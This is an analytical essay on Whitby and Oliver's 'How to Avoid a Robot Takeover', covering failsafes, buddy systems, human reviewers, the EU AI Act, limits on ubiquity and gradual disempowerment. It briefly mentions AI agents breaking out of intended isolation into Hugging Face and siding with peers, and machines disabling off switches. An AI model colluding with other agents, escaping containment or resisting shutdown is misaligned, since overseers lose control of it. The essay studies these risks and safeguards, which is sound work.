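Whitby and Oliver treat preventing a takeover as "theoretical crime prevention", in which people try not to give machines the motive, the means or the opportunity. The comparison is encouraging because a crime needs all three, so denying machines any one of them would be enough.

### Technical safeguards

Whitby and Oliver begin with four measures that they consider obvious: failsafe mechanisms, buddy systems, ethical programming and, "perhaps most importantly", humans as final arbiters. They give no details. A failsafe puts a machine into a safe state when something goes wrong, like a train brake that comes on if the driver lets go of the handle. A buddy system presumably pairs machines, or a machine and a person, so that each can check the other, as divers do. Ethical programming would address the motive for a takeover, while the other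 three measures would mostly limit the opportunity.

Whitby and Oliver expect people to adopt all four technical measures, and think a takeover would be more likely without them. They add social and political measures because the technical ones "will not be infallible".

Combining fallible safeguards helps less if they tend to fail together. Suppose a dangerous act has to get past three safeguards that each miss one such act in ten. One act in a thousand gets through if the failures are independent, but one in ten does if whatever defeats one safeguard also defeats the others.

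The machines in a buddy system are especially prone to failing together, because the easiest buddy to provide for a machine is a copy of it, which will tend to miss the same things. The copy may also side with its partner, as the agents in the Hugging Face break-in did with their peers. Failsafes have a different weakness, since a machine with a task to finish may have a reason to disable its off switch. The best argument for human arbiters is probably that a person is at least a different kind of checker.

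### The human with the last word

A final arbiter needs time to think. If a company has 100 AI agents and each asks for approval 200 times a day, its reviewers have 20,000 decisions to make daily. A reviewer who spends one minute on each request and works eight hours without a break gets through 480, so the company needs about 42 reviewers. At ten seconds per request it would need only seven, and a manager who has to cut costs will notice this. But ten seconds is hardly long enough to read a request, let alone work out its consequences.

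Even careful reviewers have trouble catching rare dangers. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 requests are harmful, and the reviewers stop 95% of these but also wrongly stop 1% of the harmless ones. Each day they would stop 19 harmful requests and about 200 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of their refusals would be mistakes. After a few weeks of complaints from colleagues, many reviewers would probably start approving nearly everything.

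The company could instead send only 1% of the requests to a person. One reviewer could deal with all 200 in under three and a half hours. But with so many requests, another machine will usually choose the 1%.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, adopts a version of the idea. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. Companies must also help overseers stay aware of their own tendency to trust the machine too much. For most of these systems, though, nobody has to approve each decision. The Act is stricter about identifying people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If the imaginary company had to do the same for all its requests, it would need 84 reviewers.

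Other governments have not gone as far. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, contrasts the EU's rules with the US federal government's reliance on voluntary risk management. On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on AI and human rights without a vote, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* But the council's resolutions do not bind governments, and paying for the reviewers is much harder than agreeing on a principle.

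### Ubiquity

Among the social and political measures, Whitby and Oliver put most emphasis on limiting the ubiquity of intelligent artifacts. They write that if these artifacts, or their effects, were everywhere, this would "greatly enhance the probability of takeover", though they don't call ubiquity a necessary condition. Because machines could become ubiquitous by taking over existing structures, they want close scrutiny of any government edict that would require all citizens to have a particular relationship to technology. Mocking Warwick, they add that an implant is one of the best ways to keep technology always with you.

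When Whitby and Oliver first presented the paper, someone objected that people already lived with ubiquitous technology and no takeover seemed imminent. Most people, for example, would be surprised to learn how many electric motors they have at home. In their fourth note, Whitby and Oliver agree that ubiquity is harmless in itself, but they worry about artifacts that have separate software and hardware and can communicate with each other.

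Technologies have always come to be used in ways that nobody first intended, but Whitby and Oliver fear that software and networks could turn this "functional creep into a functional gallop". A washing machine's motor can only turn the drum, but a device that runs on software can acquire a new function without any change to its hardware, and a network can deliver that function to millions of devices overnight. If functional creep could speed up in this way, they think, limiting ubiquity might be a necessary precaution.

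In *just an artifact*, Bryson and Kime hold instead that AI poses the same kinds of threats as factories, advertising or weapons. On the speed of change, at least, Whitby and Oliver seem to have the better argument, because an update can change AI systems around the world far faster than anyone could convert the world's factories.

More than a billion people now use AI, so it is already largely ubiquitous. They started because it was useful, or because their colleagues or employers had, and hardly ever because a government told them to. Scrutiny of government edicts would therefore have missed nearly all of this adoption. Whitby (1996) came closer in an earlier book, *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence*, which argued that new computer technologies are "largely silent and unseen", unlike the noisy and spectacular machines of the past. When AI arrives in a word processor update, for example,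 it is hard to debate whether to adopt it.

The number of users is also a crude measure of the danger. A billion people who ask a chatbot for recipes give it less power than one electricity company that lets an agent run the grid. Whitby and Oliver do not say which kind of ubiquity they would limit, or who would do it.

### Three rules from chess

In *A metaphor*, Whitby and Oliver consider whether the approach to a takeover is like a game of chess. They commend the comparison because "it is simple, and it is wrong." It appeals because it suggests two clear sides, a single result, and perhaps a game that people could win before getting on with their lives. People who think a takeover is inevitable believe that the machines have the initiative and humans will never get it back. But unlike reality, chess has a closed world and fixed rules, and it needs players who want to play. Whitby and Oliver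 use these differences to arrive at three rules for avoiding a takeover.

One rule is not to connect machines to the world "without good reason and confidence". A chess program can only move pieces, and the rule would confine other machines in a similar way. Companies now routinely connect agents to the internet because most customers have little use for an agent that can't read email or look anything up. Companies therefore nearly always have a good reason, so the rule's effect depends on its requirement for confidence. Developers can evidently be too confident, since OpenAI meant to isolate the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

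Another rule, not to let winning "come down to a particular type of intelligence", is the vaguest of the three but may be the most original. For example, a stock exchange that matches orders the instant they arrive gives a great advantage to machines, which are always faster than people. If it collected orders and matched them once a minute, speed would matter much less. A bank could also require a customer to visit a branch before moving a very large sum, so that a machine could not move the money by persuasion alone. Neither arrangement requires anyone to know the machine's goals.

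The remaining rule is not to give machines "the need or desire to actually start playing". If instrumental convergence holds for even some machines, this rule is harder to follow than it sounds, because an ordinary task could give a machine that need.

Whitby and Oliver also draw a warning from Philidor's Legacy, a famous checkmate. The attacker gives up the queen to force an enemy rook onto the square beside its own king. The king's own pieces then block every escape, and a knight delivers mate. Whitby and Oliver ask whether people could similarly lose through their "own heavy defences" if unreasonable fear led them to curtail research and miss an opportunity. The metaphor is a little strained because a missed opportunity is not a takeover, though it works better if the abandoned research would have made machines safer.

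Whitby and Oliver can consistently defend research while proposing limits on ubiquity, because studying a machine is different from putting it in every home. But those limits give less protection than they seem to, because a machine can also do harm while it is being studied. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and no customer was using them.

### Professional ethics and Whitby's later work

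Whitby and Oliver also ask researchers to keep to the highest ethical standards and to encourage public scrutiny of their work and its social and political assumptions. Most of all, they want reasoned public debate. They congratulate Warwick, de Garis and Moravec on starting the debate, and suggest it is time for "a little more reason".

Whitby later helped to write a set of professional rules. In September 2010 he and Bryson were among the people from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science who drafted principles for robotics at a meeting organised by two British research councils, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The group put the principles online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues published them formally in *Principles of robotics* (2017). The British standard on robot ethics, BS 8611, incorporates them.

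The five principles are rules for people, not for robots. The second is that "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents", and the fifth is that it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. Boden and colleagues suggest a public register, like the one for cars, as one way to do this. They also deleted a phrase that would have let manufacturers build "self-defence" into a robot, because they thought no robot should ever be armed to protect itself. They were thinking of theft and vandalism, but the decision would also deny a machine one means of resisting shutdown.

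The principles deal more with who should answer for harm than with how to prevent it, and even the first question is difficult. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points out that replacing human agency with robotic agency may affect whom people hold responsible. If one of the 42 reviewers approves a disastrous request after a minute's thought, the company can name a responsible human, but it is doubtful whether that person really had control.

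Whitby does not seem to have returned to the subject of takeover. None of the later titles in the University of Sussex list of his selected publications, which runs to 2011, is about it. They include an article calling robot nannies "oversold, unregulated, and unethical" and the chapter *Do you want a robot lover?*, both closer to cultural reliance than to tyranny. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Blay Whitby* reproduces part of an *Economist* article on industrial accidents, in which Whitby says people are doing "not enough" to protect themselves from robots. He meant robots that crush people by accident, but he was less trusting there than in the paper he wrote with Oliver. He has also taken his own advice about public debate. An undated *Biography* lists him as an adviser to the British parliament's all-party group on AI and a regular speaker in community settings.

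The public debate is bigger than it was in 2000, and AI companies now take part in it. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, note these companies' warnings that their products could threaten human existence, and argue that people should insist on more than promises of economic growth. Whitby and Oliver hoped that debate would lead to better decisions, but so far companies have been able to issue such warnings and carry on building.

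### Clearly mistaken choices

Whitby and Oliver are optimistic because they think a takeover would need many clearly mistaken choices. They see no reason why people would fail to adopt the technical safeguards, given how common "the right stuff" is among those in power and, to a lesser extent, in the general population. The phrase comes from Whitby's 1988 book, and they do not explain it in the paper. They offer no evidence that leaders have more of it than other people.

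Even leaders with excellent judgement could get this wrong, because a choice that is reasonable for the person who makes it can be bad for everyone together. Suppose two firms each earn £3 million a year while both pay for human reviewers. If only one drops its reviewers, it undercuts its rival and earns £5 million, while the rival earns nothing. If both drop them, they compete the savings away, have more accidents, and earn £1 million each. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Each firm does better without reviewers whatever the other does, so both drop them and end up poorer, even though neither manager has made a clear mistake.

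*A metaphor* ends with the suggestion that no one could take over because "We play against ourselves". But the two firms are also people playing against people, and both lose.

A law that fined firms more than £2 million for dropping reviewers would make it more profitable to keep them, as long as inspectors always caught offenders. If inspectors caught only half, the fine would have to be more than £4 million. The two firms might also keep their reviewers without a law if they expected to compete for many years and each could see what the other was doing. That is much harder with hundreds of firms, or with a rival in a country that has no such fine.

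Whitby and Oliver are right that a takeover would require people to make many choices, and that people could choose differently. But their optimism depends on their claim that these choices would be *clearly* mistaken, which is much less convincing.

### Dependence without a motive

Competition matters even more in the second scenario, cultural reliance. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without any machine trying to take it. Economies and governments now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even totalitarian governments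 need people to staff their police.

If machines could do all this work better or more cheaply, companies and governments would have much less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a firm that kept strict human oversight would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that relied on human officials and soldiers would fall behind its rivals. People might even grow richer for a while as they lost influence.

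The obvious remedies can cause problems of their own. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more burdensome such a rule is, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

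*How to Avoid a Robot Takeover* offers little defence against gradual loss of control. Whitby and Oliver's main argument against tyranny is that machines need not want power, but humans could gradually lose control even to machines that do exactly what their owners ask. The risk taxonomy in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as involving many agents rather than one. Human arbiters could also stay in their posts throughout, approving what they no longer understand. An answer to tyranny therefore does not carry over to gradual loss of control, although Whitby and Oliver had hoped it would.

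Perri 6 thought that if machines gained power by legitimate means, it would hardly be a takeover. But a legitimate transfer of power could still be harmful, and it would be harder to resist because there would be no obvious moment to object.

The case for gradual disempowerment has weaknesses too. It assumes that machines will replace people in almost all work, and the oil comparison is weaker than it looks. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil.

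Jedlička objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline, so in their account society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". People threatened by machines have often organised against them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička adds that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. He also expects countries to diverge, and suggests the EU may be better able than the US to absorb job losses.

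This is a fair criticism of any claim that the slide is inevitable, and Whitby and Oliver would presumably welcome it. But the machine-breakers did not stop the machines, and Jedlička himself says that their direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had power because the studios still needed their scripts. A strike by people whose work nobody needs is not much of a threat, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments with advanced AI to become better at stopping protests before they grow. Resistance is therefore much more likely to work early, while employers and governments still depend on the people who resist, but that is also when the danger is easiest to dismiss.
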